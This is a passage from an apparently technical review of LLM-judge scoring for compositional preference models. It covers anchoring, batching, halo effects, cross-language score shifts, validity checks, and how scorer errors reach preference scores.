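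Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the human raters gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that hardly vary usually correlate weakly with anything. A cleaner test would compare the 0.979 with the correlation between GPT-4's own scores from separate calls.

In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different positions in the list and used GPT-3.5 as the scorer. Agreement with experts was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Agreement was lower at later positions, but it didn't fall steadily, and the differences are small and reported without error margins.

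Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 1,021 texts twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with all of a text's criteria in one joint request. Each method produced 5,003 verdicts per model. Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated the joint requests for about a tenth of the texts to measure ordinary variation between runs.

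| Model | Verdicts that differ between joint and separate | Verdicts that differ when the joint request is repeated | Cost of separate requests relative to joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 |

More than half of the differences between separate and joint requests would probably have appeared from rerunning the same method. On the repeated texts, switching methods changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same method did. A model update could explain part of this remaining difference, because the separate requests ran eight days before the joint ones and the model names did not specify a fixed version.

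Joint scoring clearly changed accuracy against human labels in only four of 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets of texts). For Luna and Gemini, it was about six points more accurate on essays by language learners and about five points less accurate in one other case each. Anchoring may be weaker in this newer test because these models reason before they answer, whereas Stureborg and colleagues asked for the number first.

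Scores can become too similar to each other without becoming less accurate individually. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this similarity on essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers grade on five competencies. He fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the scorer's strictness and the competency's difficulty, then correlated the model's prediction errors between competencies. A positive correlation means that a scorer who is unexpectedly generous on one competency tends to be generous on the others too.

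For six inexpensive models, separate calls lowered the median of this correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. The analysis was exploratory, but it supports separate calls more directly than the accuracy figures do.

### What one call per feature costs

Go and colleagues score each feature in a separate call, so earlier scores cannot anchor later ones. Scoring the features jointly would have reduced the number of calls per collection from 520,000 to 40,000.

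Scoring each criterion separately need not raise the cost as much as it raises the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, it took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. More than half of the cost was for generated text, mainly reasoning, and the models produce much of that text for each criterion whether they score the criteria separately or together. Some providers also charge less for text that many prompts share at the start, because they can store and reuse the result of processing it.

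Neither saving helps much with the original CPM prompts. The answer is a single number, so nearly all of the compute goes to reading the prompt. The template also names the feature before it shows the conversation, so the thirteen prompts for a reply diverge almost at the start. Putting the conversation and the reply first and the feature last would let a server process the long shared part once, but a developer would have to check whether the new order changes the scores.

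### Why separately scored features still rise and fall together

Go and colleagues scored each feature in a separate call but still found mostly positive correlations between features on HH-RLHF, which they attribute to features that address similar dimensions. Some of the overlap comes from the wording of the prompts, since the prompt for detail asks whether a reply "provides enough detail to be helpful". Good properties also tend to occur together in real text. For example, an off-topic reply is rarely helpful.

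Another possible cause is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a text shifts its scores on several features at once. Scoring each feature in a separate call can't rule this out, because every call contains the same text.

Some of the printed GPT-3.5 scores look like a halo effect, because the readability scores seem to follow how good the answers are. The reply that credits the *Mona Lisa* to Bernini, a plain sentence of thirteen words, scored six points lower for readability than the correct reply about Leonardo, which is longer and no simpler. "Robots", a weak but possible answer to the question about Java, scored seven points higher for readability than "Manager", a useless answer to a question about why someone is a bad chief executive, though both are single common words. These are only a few examples.

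Correlations between feature scores cannot separate the explanations. Suppose the score on feature $j$ is

$$X_j = \tau_j + h + e_j,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the true level, $h$ is the shared impression and $e_j$ is random error, all with the same variances for every feature and with $h$ and the errors independent of everything else. The correlation between the scores on features $j$ and $k$ is then

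$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tau_j, \tau_k) + \operatorname{Var}(h)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau) + \operatorname{Var}(h) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If the true levels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the shared impression $h$ and the independent error $e$ each have a variance of 0.5, the scores correlate at $0.8/2 = 0.4$. Without a shared impression, true levels that correlate at 0.6 would give the same score correlation, $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$. It matters which case holds because a shared error does not average out when the feature scores are added together.

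Human ratings are an imperfect reference because people show halo effects too. Sunkavalli analysed eleven models and two trained raters together on two sets of English school essays. On one set, the median correlation of the residuals was 0.19 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters. But when he analysed the same human ratings without the models, the values were between 0.00 and 0.26. Because the figure depends so much on the analysis, it can show that separate calls reduce the halo effect, but not how much of it remains.

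### Several texts in one prompt

Developers can also save money by putting many texts in one prompt and asking for a score for each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether the neighbouring texts affect the scores. For each of three tasks, they randomly divided 2,000 texts into batches of 25, twice. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated the harmfulness of online comments, graded short student answers and assigned stars to reviews. A cutoff on each scale turned the rating into a decision, such as harmful or not.

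New batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmfulness and student answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the text labels changed at most 4% to 8%, depending on the model and task. On star ratings, where the models agreed closely with the true ratings, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of the decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harmfulness and student answers when given new batches.

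In one case, a model graded a correct student answer as correct with a probability of 0.97 when the answer was alone in the prompt. When the same answer appeared in three random batches, the model graded it partly correct in two, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and correct in the third. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same grade if the other answers in the prompt changed.

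Comparing the scores with human labels hardly revealed the problem. Xie and Alanwar measured how often a text on the positive side of the human labels ranked above one on the negative side, and for the five smaller models batching changed this rate by −0.033 to +0.010. Some texts moved up and others down, so the models put different pairs in the wrong order, but about as many as before.

To find out why the surrounding context changes the score, one experiment stopped a model just before it rated a target text and replaced part of the preceding context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Anchoring on earlier verdicts is therefore only part of the effect, because the neighbouring texts also influence the decisions on their own.

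Averaging over batches only partly helps. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the text alone in 8% to 18% of cases, so batching shifts scores in a consistent direction as well as adding noise. The direction can depend on the text's position in the prompt. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared relevance scores for search passages judged in a batch and one by one. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way, but Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave far lower scores to batched passages, except those at the very front.

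Xie and Alanwar recommend putting only one text in each prompt when the judgement is ambiguous, and storing the shared instructions to save money. CPM feature scores already use one text per prompt.

### The same number for a child and a chemist

With one feature and one text per call, the query, the language and the subject still vary. Pointwise scores are useful across queries only if the same number means the same amount in every context, a property called *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, gives the formal definition. With $\tau$ for the true level and $g$ for the context, it requires

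$$F(X \mid \tau, g) = F(X \mid \tau),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the score $X$. Once the true level is known, the context gives no further information about the score.

Invariance to context is hard to test when the true level of a feature depends on the context. For example, the CPM prompt asks how readable a reply is for the person who asked the question, so a paragraph on oxidation states should score low after a child's question about rust and high after a chemist's. Invariance means that if a child finds one reply exactly as easy as a chemist finds another, the two replies should get the same score.

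A test would need replies to both kinds of question and a measure of readability independent of the scorer, such as comprehension tests given to children and chemists. The researcher would then match replies that their intended readers found equally easy and compare the scores. The numbers below are invented to show three possible results.

| True readability for the asker | Score after the child's question | Score after the chemist's question, with an offset | Score after the chemist's question, with a different stretch |
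|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

An offset makes every reply to the chemist score two points too low. A different stretch puts the scores closer together than they should be, but replies of average readability still get the same score in both contexts, so a test that compared only average replies would not detect this. *Position* also describes a weaker condition, *metric invariance*, which allows offsets but requires the same stretch in every context.

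The matching is the hardest part. The standard method in educational testing, *differential item functioning*, checks whether a question is equally hard for people of equal ability in different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that "equal ability" is poorly defined for language models in different languages, because the language affects how well they perform. Readability has a similar problem. If a child answers 80% of an easy quiz correctly and a chemist answers 80% of a hard one correctly, they may not have found their texts equally easy.

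### Languages and subjects

Translation is a practical way around the matching problem because it keeps the content the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used questions and replies that professionals had translated, so that each was available in 23 languages. Four prompted models rated them from 1 to 5. The average score differed by about half a point between the most leniently and most strictly scored languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. For GPT-4.1-mini, tested separately, the gap was 0.55 to 0.63 points, and for Qwen3-32B it was 0.71 to 1.28.

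Text in languages with less of a presence on the web tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues also translated the scoring instructions, so some of the shift for prompted models may come from the instructions' wording. Wording can't fully explain the pattern, because four trained reward models showed a similar one without receiving instructions. The models tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but scores still differed by language after Zhou and colleagues controlled for predictability.

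*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports Fu and Liu's earlier finding that a model's verdicts on the same content in different languages had a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.3. A shift in scores between languages would lower this agreement even if the ranking within each language stayed the same.

Texts on different subjects can't be paired the way a text and its translation can, so researchers have to rely on human ratings to decide which scores should match. Sunkavalli compared models with trained raters on four sets of English school essays, each with its own assignment and marking guide. The table shows how far three of the models' average scores were from the human average, as a percentage of the scale's length.

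| Scorer | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −42.3 | −26.7 | −31.9 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −23.4 | −8.0 | −31.6 | −1.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −9.3 | −4.4 | −27.8 | −5.0 |
| One human rater against the other | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Qwen3-32B was almost as lenient as the trained raters on one set of essays, but stricter than them by nearly a third of the scale on another. Adding the same number to all its scores therefore wouldn't correct them. The two sets also have different marking guides, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the subject.

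How widely the models spread their scores also varied between essay sets. To measure this, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first human rating and compared the models' scores with the second. With one rating for both steps, essays that the rater had overrated by chance would collect in the top group and make the models look too strict there. On sets 1 and 7, all eleven models became stricter relative to the human rater as the essays improved, which means their scores were too close together. Set 2 showed no such pattern. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the typical model spread its scores too widely.

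### Which context errors matter for preferences

A simple model shows when these errors affect a preference. Let the score of reply $y$ to query $x$ be

$$s(x, y) = a(x)\,\tau(y) + b(x),$$

leaving out random error. The stretch is $a(x)$ and the offset is $b(x)$. For two replies to the same query,

$$s(x, y_1) - s(x, y_2) = a(x)\,\big(\tau(y_1) - \tau(y_2)\big).$$

Subtracting the scores of two replies to the same query removes a constant offset but not a stretch. A compositional preference model uses only these differences to fit its weights and to choose among replies to one query, so scoring two points too low for chemists does no harm unless scores reach the ends of the scale. For example, an offset of +2 turns both an 8 and a 9 into a 10, which erases the difference between the replies.

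A positive stretch can't change which of two replies scores higher on one feature, but it can change which has the higher total across several features. With the GPT-3.5 weights, each point of readability adds 0.059 to the preference score. If two replies differ by four points in true readability, the easier one gains 0.236 when the stretch is 1 and 0.118 when it is 0.5. If the other features add 0.18 more to the harder reply's score, the easier reply wins by 0.056 after the child's question and loses by 0.062 after the chemist's. If the stretch had halved every feature difference, the easier reply would have won both times, but its probability of winning would have been closer to one half after the chemist's question.

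People may also care less about readability when a chemist is asking. Preference data can't distinguish this lower weight from a smaller stretch, because the prediction depends only on the product of the weight and the stretch.

For replies to different queries, the difference is

$$s(x_1, y_1) - s(x_2, y_2) = a(x_1)\,\tau(y_1) - a(x_2)\,\tau(y_2) + b(x_1) - b(x_2),$$

and neither error cancels. This affects anyone who applies one cutoff to all queries or compares average scores between subjects. Standardising the features doesn't help, because Go and colleagues use one mean and one standard deviation per feature for the whole collection.

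In the language experiment, the trained reward models of Zhou and colleagues usually picked the better of two replies in every language, often more than 90% of the time. Yet with a single cutoff that accepted half of all replies, the acceptance rate differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One model scored a poor reply about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the filter, even though the model ranked that reply below the better one in both languages. High accuracy on pairs also doesn't show that scores are scaled equally across languages, because multiplying all the scores in one language by a positive number leaves the order within each pair unchanged.

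The offset cancels only if both replies have the same context. If one reply is in English and the other in Chinese, each may have its own offset even though the query is the same. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) proposes a check for pairwise scorers that compares an answer with its translation, which should usually result in a tie. Batching causes the same problem when two replies to one query are in different batches.

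Like other recurring errors, offsets between queries count as part of the true score and so raise reliability. Suppose the variance is 3 for the offsets, 1 for the true differences among replies to the same query, and 1 for random error. Reliability over the whole collection is then $(3 + 1)/5 = 0.8$. Among replies to the same query it is $1/2 = 0.5$, which is the relevant figure for choosing between them.

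## Whether the score measures the named property

If a scorer gives a reply the same 8 for factuality on every run, it is natural to trust the 8. But a score can repeat perfectly and still measure something else, such as how confident the reply sounds. If random error is unrelated to the property, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(X, \tau) = \operatorname{corr}(T, \tau)\,\sqrt{\rho},$$

where $X$ is the score, $\tau$ the true level of the property, $T$ the average score over many repetitions and $\rho$ the reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between score and property can't exceed 0.71. A reliability of 1 removes that limit, but $\operatorname{corr}(T, \tau)$ can still be anything, including zero. Low reliability rules out high validity, and high reliability guarantees nothing.

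### Scores that repeat but disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the repeatability of model scores separately from their agreement with human ratings. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote three replies to each of 100 questions. Nine people rated the overall quality of every reply from 0 to 100, and two open models scored each reply three times using one fixed rubric.

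| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average distance from the human rating, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount of overrating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The scorer that gave the same score more often when rerun was further from the human ratings. Random error explains almost none of the disagreement, because each scorer's scores barely changed between runs and the average of nine human ratings had a reliability of 0.996. Leniency doesn't explain the low correlations either, since adding 23 points to every score doesn't change a correlation.

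The two scorers correlated with each other at 0.531, more than either did with human ratings. If they shared only the quality that people perceived, that correlation would be about 0.09, the product of their correlations with human ratings (0.275 × 0.340). So they also share a tendency that is absent from the human ratings, and a developer who validated one scorer against the other would overestimate the accuracy of both.

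The human ratings are oddly consistent. Pairs of annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, while the trained essay raters in Sunkavalli's data reached 0.62 to 0.77. Perhaps many of GPT-2's replies were plainly wrong and so easy to rate, although that should have helped the scorers too. The exact repeats may be partly due to the decoding settings. Tiwari doesn't state the temperature, and at zero exact repeats would be nearly automatic. The scorers are small models from 2024 and rated overall quality, so the gap may be quite different in size for a current model scoring a single feature.

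### Agreement with people and its ceiling

A valid score should agree with an independent measurement of the same property, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. It should change when only that property changes, and stay the same when only other things change. Scores for different properties should also be distinguishable, which is *discriminant validity*. A few scores that look plausible are much weaker evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls this plausibility *face validity* and warns that language models have high face validity even when they are wrong.

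One simple check is whether different scorers agree on the same property. Licht and colleagues found at best moderate agreement, even within one family of models. When the property was fear of immigration, the human comparisons gave a symmetric distribution with two peaks, which none of the models reproduced. Scorers that disagree this much can't all be measuring the property well. Even if they had agreed, they might have shared an error, as Tiwari's two scorers seem to.

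Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's scores with human ratings, and disagreement among the human raters limits the result. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the best models' scores correlated with one trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the essay set. On the set of long narratives, a model's scores reached 0.69, while the second human rater's reached only 0.62.

If the two raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their correlation of 0.62 is also the reliability of a single human rating. A scorer that matched the raters' shared judgement exactly would then correlate with one of them at $\sqrt{0.62} = 0.79$. The second rater falls short of 0.79 because of random error, which a repeatable scorer mostly lacks. The model's 0.69 should therefore be compared with 0.79, and exceeding 0.62 doesn't make the model better than a person.

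Correlation also does not depend on the level of the scores. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, yet their averages differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Sunkavalli compared the size of the errors and found that the best model was closer to one human rater than the other rater was on only one of the four English sets. These model scores were already averages over three runs, so more runs would not have closed the gap.

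The ceiling is calculated as if the raters' shared judgement were correct. If most raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, a scorer that makes the same mistake will agree with them more closely than one that checks the facts.

### Changing the property and nothing else

Edited texts avoid part of this problem, because people only have to say whether an edit changed the property. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a scorer with two numbers:

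$$S = \Pr(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit leaves the property alone}),$$
$$R = \Pr(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the edit changes the property}).$$

A scorer that always outputs 7 has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its score after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither responds to the property, so a high value of $S$ or $R$ alone is little evidence that a scorer measures it. Chen and colleagues argue that most research on scorer bias has measured only $S$.

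The property Chen and colleagues study is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. If a claim says that a method may improve performance in one river basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens what the claim covers, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Three annotators compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

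Seven models then graded the claims. For each model, Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff at which at least 90% of the neutral edits left the verdict unchanged.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | yes | 44.5% |
| Deletion of a condition | yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | yes | 35.8% |
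| Wider population | yes | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier | yes | 23.5% |
| Deletion of a hedge such as "may" | yes | 21.0% |
| New clause order | no | 8.4% |
| New register | no | 5.3% |
| New formatting | no | 2.9% |

Averaged over the models, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The scorers responded to the property, since real changes moved the verdict about six times as often as neutral ones, but about two thirds of the real changes left the verdict unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. All seven models changed their verdicts more often for wider coverage than for greater certainty, though for one of them the difference was only 0.003.

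The test is somewhat harsh. The annotators saw both versions together, while each verdict came from a grade for a single claim. People grading claims one at a time would probably miss some changes too. A cutoff strict enough to filter out neutral edits will also filter out small but correct changes in the grade.

Human disagreement also limits what edits can test, because an edit has no correct effect on the score if people can't agree whether it changed the property. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding and extra explanation among the neutral edits, but dropped both because annotators often disagreed about whether such additions strengthened a claim. Pairwise agreement for extra explanation was only 0.404.

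A comparable test for the features of a compositional preference model would be to replace technical terms in a reply with plain ones. The readability score should rise and the factuality score should stay the same. Inserting a false date should lower the factuality score without changing the readability score.

### Telling one property from another

A test like this could also detect a halo effect, where one property of a text affects the score for another. For example, if a false date lowers the readability score, the scorer is not rating readability alone. Correlations between feature scores can't distinguish a halo effect from properties that really occur together.

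Without edited texts, researchers can compare several correlations at once. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Scorer's factuality and human factuality | 0.45 |
| Scorer's factuality and human detail | 0.55 |
| Scorer's factuality and scorer's detail | 0.80 |
| Human factuality and human detail | 0.30 |

The factuality score follows human ratings of detail more closely than human ratings of factuality, and it mostly repeats the scorer's own rating of detail, so it has almost no discriminant validity. The 0.45 shows some convergent validity, which taken alone would look like moderate support for the score.

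*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* concludes from a review of earlier work that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. It also reports that they frequently apply their own interpretation of a popular criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. If so, a careful definition may not be enough to separate two features that people often mention together.

The most extreme case of overlap between scores comes from Stureborg and colleagues, who got nearly identical coherence and consistency scores from GPT-4 in a single answer. Asking for each score in a separate call reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

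Human ratings of single properties can contain a halo too, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo point out in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). A scorer with a similar halo will then agree better with the human ratings used to validate it.

### Predictable text and long text

Language models may favour text that they find easy to predict. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*,

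$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Stureborg and colleagues grouped news summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group with a GPT-3 model.

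| Feature | GPT-4 rating of 2 | GPT-4 rating of 5 | Expert rating of 2 | Expert rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Like GPT-4, the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, which makes sense because awkward sentences are hard to predict. The difference was nearly the same for GPT-4 and the experts on fluency, but on coherence it was more than six times as large for GPT-4 (2.81 against 0.44).

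The link between GPT-4's coherence ratings and the perplexity of the source articles is harder to justify, because only the summaries were being rated. The articles' perplexity was 8.32 for summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 and 6.51 for those it rated 5. For summaries that experts rated 2 and 5, it was almost the same, at 7.67 and 7.63.

These averages come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, have no error margins, and don't show that predictability caused the higher scores. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2026 when they compared translations of the same texts, with less predictable text tending to get higher scores. Predictability correlates with different things in summaries than in translations, so a developer can't assume that more predictable text will score higher or lower.

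The evidence here for length bias is weak, despite its reputation as the classic bias of these scorers. In Tiwari's data, length correlated with the scores at 0.091 for Llama and −0.108 for Qwen, and with the human ratings at 0.159. Controlling for length barely changed the scorers' agreement with people. The replies had at most 365 characters, so the data don't cover long answers. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.025 to 0.114 between the length of a sentence and its grade. They also cite a 2026 audit of 21 scorers and about 541,000 judgements that found a negligible preference for verbose answers.

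The human data may be the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which of two replies a dataset labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
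| RewardBench 2 | construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | construction of the pairs | 54.7% |

A scorer that responded only to such features could agree with two thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues can't tell how much those votes reflect a real preference for longer answers. RewardBench was supposed to prevent a bias towards length, but the shorter reply is correct in 59.7% of its pairs. Such a scorer comes closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents each answer in several styles.

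A score can rise with reply length and still measure the named property. Longer replies usually contain more detail, so a detail score completely unrelated to length would be suspicious, but a factuality score that rose with length would need some other justification.

### Factuality

A scorer can rate readability mostly from the question and the reply. Factuality depends on facts outside the text, and a scorer without search tools can only compare a claim with what it learned in training. If it did not learn the relevant fact, it still returns a number, and that number may be the same on every run.

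Suppose a scorer knows the answer for 80% of claims and otherwise accepts anything plausible. If every claim is plausible and half are false, it judges 90% of all claims correctly but only 50% of those it doesn't know. A test on common knowledge would not reveal how much worse it performs on an obscure subject.

Tiwari's results by category partly support this picture. Factual questions were the easiest category, with correlations of 0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen, while neither scorer exceeded 0.16 on reasoning or writing. Factuality is therefore not always the hardest thing to rate, at least when the questions are simple and a weak model writes the replies. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for Llama, which fits the suggestion in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a model's skill at a task affects how validly it scores that task. Each category contains only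 60 replies, and the ratings were for overall quality.

Go and colleagues print four replies to the question about the *Mona Lisa*, and the factuality scores convert back to whole points.

| Content of the reply | Wrong about | Factuality | Helpfulness (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Leonardo, in the Louvre | nothing | 10 | 1.909 |
| By "Gian Lorenzo da Sica", late 18th century | painter and century | 5 | 0.859 |
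| By Leonardo, in 1853, under a different title | date and title | 2 | −0.540 |
| By Gian Lorenzo Bernini, 16th century | painter | 1 | −0.890 |

GPT-3.5 evidently distinguished the correct reply from the false ones, but its scores for the false replies follow helpfulness rather than the number of errors. The da Sica reply is longer and more detailed than the other two false replies, and a good general impression may have raised its factuality score. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have learned enough about Bernini, a famous sculptor, to contradict the claim, but nothing about a painter called da Sica.

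Very short replies also got low factuality scores without saying anything false. The reply "Robots" to a question about what one can create with Java got a 2, although people do program robots in Java. The reply "Manager" to a question about why someone is a bad chief executive got a 1, the score for "egregiously incorrect". That reply doesn't answer the question, but it is hardly a factual error.

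Factuality and helpfulness scores correlate at about 0.95 across the fourteen replies that Go and colleagues print with feature scores. Some correlation is expected because correct answers are usually more helpful. Go and colleagues also chose these replies to illustrate good and bad answers, which inflates the correlation. These few examples from a March 2023 model cannot establish an error rate, but they are what we would expect to see if the factuality score were largely a second rating of how good the answer is.

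### A mislabelled score can still predict

A score can help predict what people choose even if it doesn't measure the property it is named after. Logistic regression doesn't use the names of its inputs, so renaming "factuality" to "feature 4" would not change any prediction. If "factuality" measures how complete and convincing an answer looks, and people prefer such answers, its weight in the preference model is justified. The reliability of the win rates that Go and colleagues report therefore doesn't depend on what the features measure.

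The argument supports the predictions but not the explanation of them. Go and colleagues present the weights as a direct indication of what drives the model's decisions, and they say that the model gives higher scores to replies that are detailed and factually correct. The claim about detail and correctness depends on whether the features measure the properties they are named after.

The two scorers give reason to doubt that the score measures the named property. Both sets of weights below come from the same kind of model, fitted to human choices in HH-RLHF with the same feature prompts.

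| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

The rank correlation between the two scorers' weights is only 0.27 over all fourteen features, although Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent except for a few features. Detail and factuality do keep their ranks. But with everything else equal, the weights from one scorer suggest that people like readable replies and those from the other suggest that they dislike them, and people's values can't depend on which scorer a researcher picked. Overlapping features make individual weights unstable, so mislabelling may not be the whole explanation, but either way the weights can't be taken as a list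 of what people value.

The names also matter to anyone who wants to change the model. A developer who cares about accuracy might double the factuality weight. In the *Mona Lisa* example, that would move the correct reply further ahead of the da Sica reply, as intended. But it would also add 0.21 to the da Sica reply's lead over the Bernini reply, even though the Bernini reply has fewer errors.

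## How scorer errors reach the preference score

Scorer errors affect a compositional preference model in two ways. An error in a new reply's feature scores passes through the weights into that reply's preference score, and errors in the feature scores used for training change the weights.

### Errors in the scores of a new reply

Once the weights are fixed, the preference score is a sum, and so is its error. If feature $c$ has a weight of $w_c$ per raw point and the scorer is off by $e_c$ points, the preference score is off by $\sum_c w_c e_c$. The variance of this error is

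$$w^\top S\, w = \sum_c w_c^2 \operatorname{Var}(e_c) + 2\sum_{c<d} w_c w_d \operatorname{Cov}(e_c, e_d),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $S$ is the table of the errors' variances and covariances. The first sum depends on the size of the errors, and the second on whether errors on different features go together.

The GPT-3.5 weights for HH-RLHF can illustrate the formula. One raw point adds 0.116 to the preference score for detail, 0.086 for helpfulness, 0.059 for readability, 0.053 for factuality and 0.020 for context. Suppose the error on each of these features has a standard deviation of one point. This is an invented figure, because Go and colleagues did not measure the errors, and the example ignores the other nine features. If the errors are all independent, the difference between two replies' preference scores has an error with a standard deviation of

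$$\sqrt{2\,(0.116^2 + 0.086^2 + 0.059^2 + 0.053^2 + 0.020^2)} = 0.23.$$

At the other extreme, the scorer's general impression of a reply shifts all five of its scores by the same amount. The weights are then summed before being squared, which doubles the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2} \times 0.334 = 0.47$.

The table shows how often such errors would put the worse reply first, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The lead is the difference between the two replies' preference scores if there were no errors.

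| Lead of the better reply | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 | Same error on all five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.06% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 27% | 34% |

The five features gave the correct *Mona Lisa* reply a lead of 0.76 over the "da Sica" reply. Errors of this size would rarely reverse that ranking, but they would often reverse the ranking of two similar answers. Even a modest correlation between the errors matters, because with five features there are ten covariances to add up.

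The weights also determine how much each feature's error affects the preference score. Detail and factuality both have a one-point error, but when errors are independent, detail accounts for about half of the error variance and factuality for only a tenth. When errors are shared, negative weights can help. If a general impression raises every feature score, the errors in negatively weighted features can partly offset those in positively weighted ones.

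A systematic error shifts the total in one direction. If a scorer gives long replies one point too many on all five features, every long reply gains 0.334 over a short one, the same gain as from almost three extra points for detail.

### Why differences are less reliable than scores

A preference depends on the difference between two replies' scores, and that difference is usually less reliable than the scores. Set the variance of the scores to 1, and let $\rho$ be their reliability, so that the error variance is $1 - \rho$. If the two replies' scores have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are independent, the difference has a variance of $2(1 - r)$, of which $2(1 - \rho)$ is error. The reliability of the difference is therefore

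$$\rho_D = 1 - \frac{1 - \rho}{1 - r} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

With a scorer reliability of $\rho = 0.8$ and a correlation of $r = 0.5$ between the two replies' scores, the reliability of their difference is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Two replies to the same query share features such as subject and difficulty. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share but leaves both errors. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where subtracting a baseline from a person's test result removes real differences between people and so raises the share of error.

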